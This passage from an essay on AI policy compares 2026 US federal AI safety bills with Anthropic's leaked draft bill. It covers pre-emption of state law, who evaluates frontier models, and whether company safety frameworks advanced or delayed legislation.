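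Those figures come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for, including ones that may be years away. Anthropic's draft instead uses them to define what the government must prove before it can act. Suppose evaluators think a model has a 2 per cent chance of enabling a $20 billion cyberattack in the next three years. SB 53 requires the developer to address this risk in its framework, but under the draft, the government's lawyers would have to argue that an attack this unlikely, with no known date, was "imminent".

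Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous model, and could prevent stronger regulation. Anthropic replied that the draft put ideas it had published in June into legal language, and didn't include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was unconvinced, because such a draft shows legislators what the company is prepared to accept.

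That is a first mover's advantage in Congress instead of on a committee, because later proposals look strict or lenient in comparison with the first one. But it works only if legislators have nothing better to start from, and by October they had something better. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company called this wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

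### The bills in Congress

The federal bills of 2026 borrowed a good deal from company practice and then moved away from what the companies had asked for. The first major bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared as a discussion draft in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) finds that the draft's main safety sections drew heavily on recent state laws, which had drawn on the companies' frameworks. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws on how companies develop AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its pre-emption of state law made it worse than nothing.

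Suppose one state requires developers to publish their tests, a second also requires an audit, and a third is about to require a minimum test score. A federal law that requires audits would raise the requirements in the first state. If it allowed stricter state laws, it would not weaken requirements elsewhere. If it overrode them, the third state could not introduce its minimum score, and no other state could try one until the ban ended.

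Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the safety part separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. Senate negotiators then worked on a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models, imposed a duty of care on developers and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December there were three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

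| Text | Who assesses models | Can the government block a release? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Licensed private organisations, twice a year | Relies mainly on disclosure and penalties | Three-year bar on rules for developing models |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Registered evaluators, whom developers may pay | Only for an imminent catastrophe, through a court | Overrides some |
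| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | Keeps stronger ones |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, every advanced model needs approval | Keeps stronger ones |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes, if a model is unacceptably dangerous | Keeps stronger ones |

Of the three bills, SAFE differs most from the companies' texts. Under SAFE, the government would write the safety standards, and CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models improve. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Representative Celeste Maloy. Congress had passed none of the bills by early December.

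### Were the company texts building law or delaying it?

The companies' frameworks helped California write its law. Without them, the state would have had to invent a way to regulate models its officials had never tested. It adopted the companies' format and added penalties, which gave other states a law to extend.

There is less evidence that the voluntary plans of September delayed federal law. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate negotiations had stalled. Their report came out hours before Trump signed the accord, so the signing can't have caused the stall, though senators may have known that an accord was coming. If the accord was meant to make a strict law less likely, it had not had much effect by December, when the bills were stronger than in the summer and no longer overrode stricter state laws.

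The companies also behaved differently. In September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory rules before it adjourned, and endorsed four more California bills, including some it had previously declined to support. It said it had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI's abilities. A company that only wanted delay would have had little reason to do this. Anthropic also wanted a law, but its draft would have limited what the government could do. Meta and Nvidia helped to stop a regulator and then signed a voluntary accord, which fits the forestalling model better, although nobody has shown that this was their plan.

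The company texts could still substitute for law, because Congress is slow. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would work until July 2028 mainly under state laws, the accord and whatever the Standards Authority had written by then.
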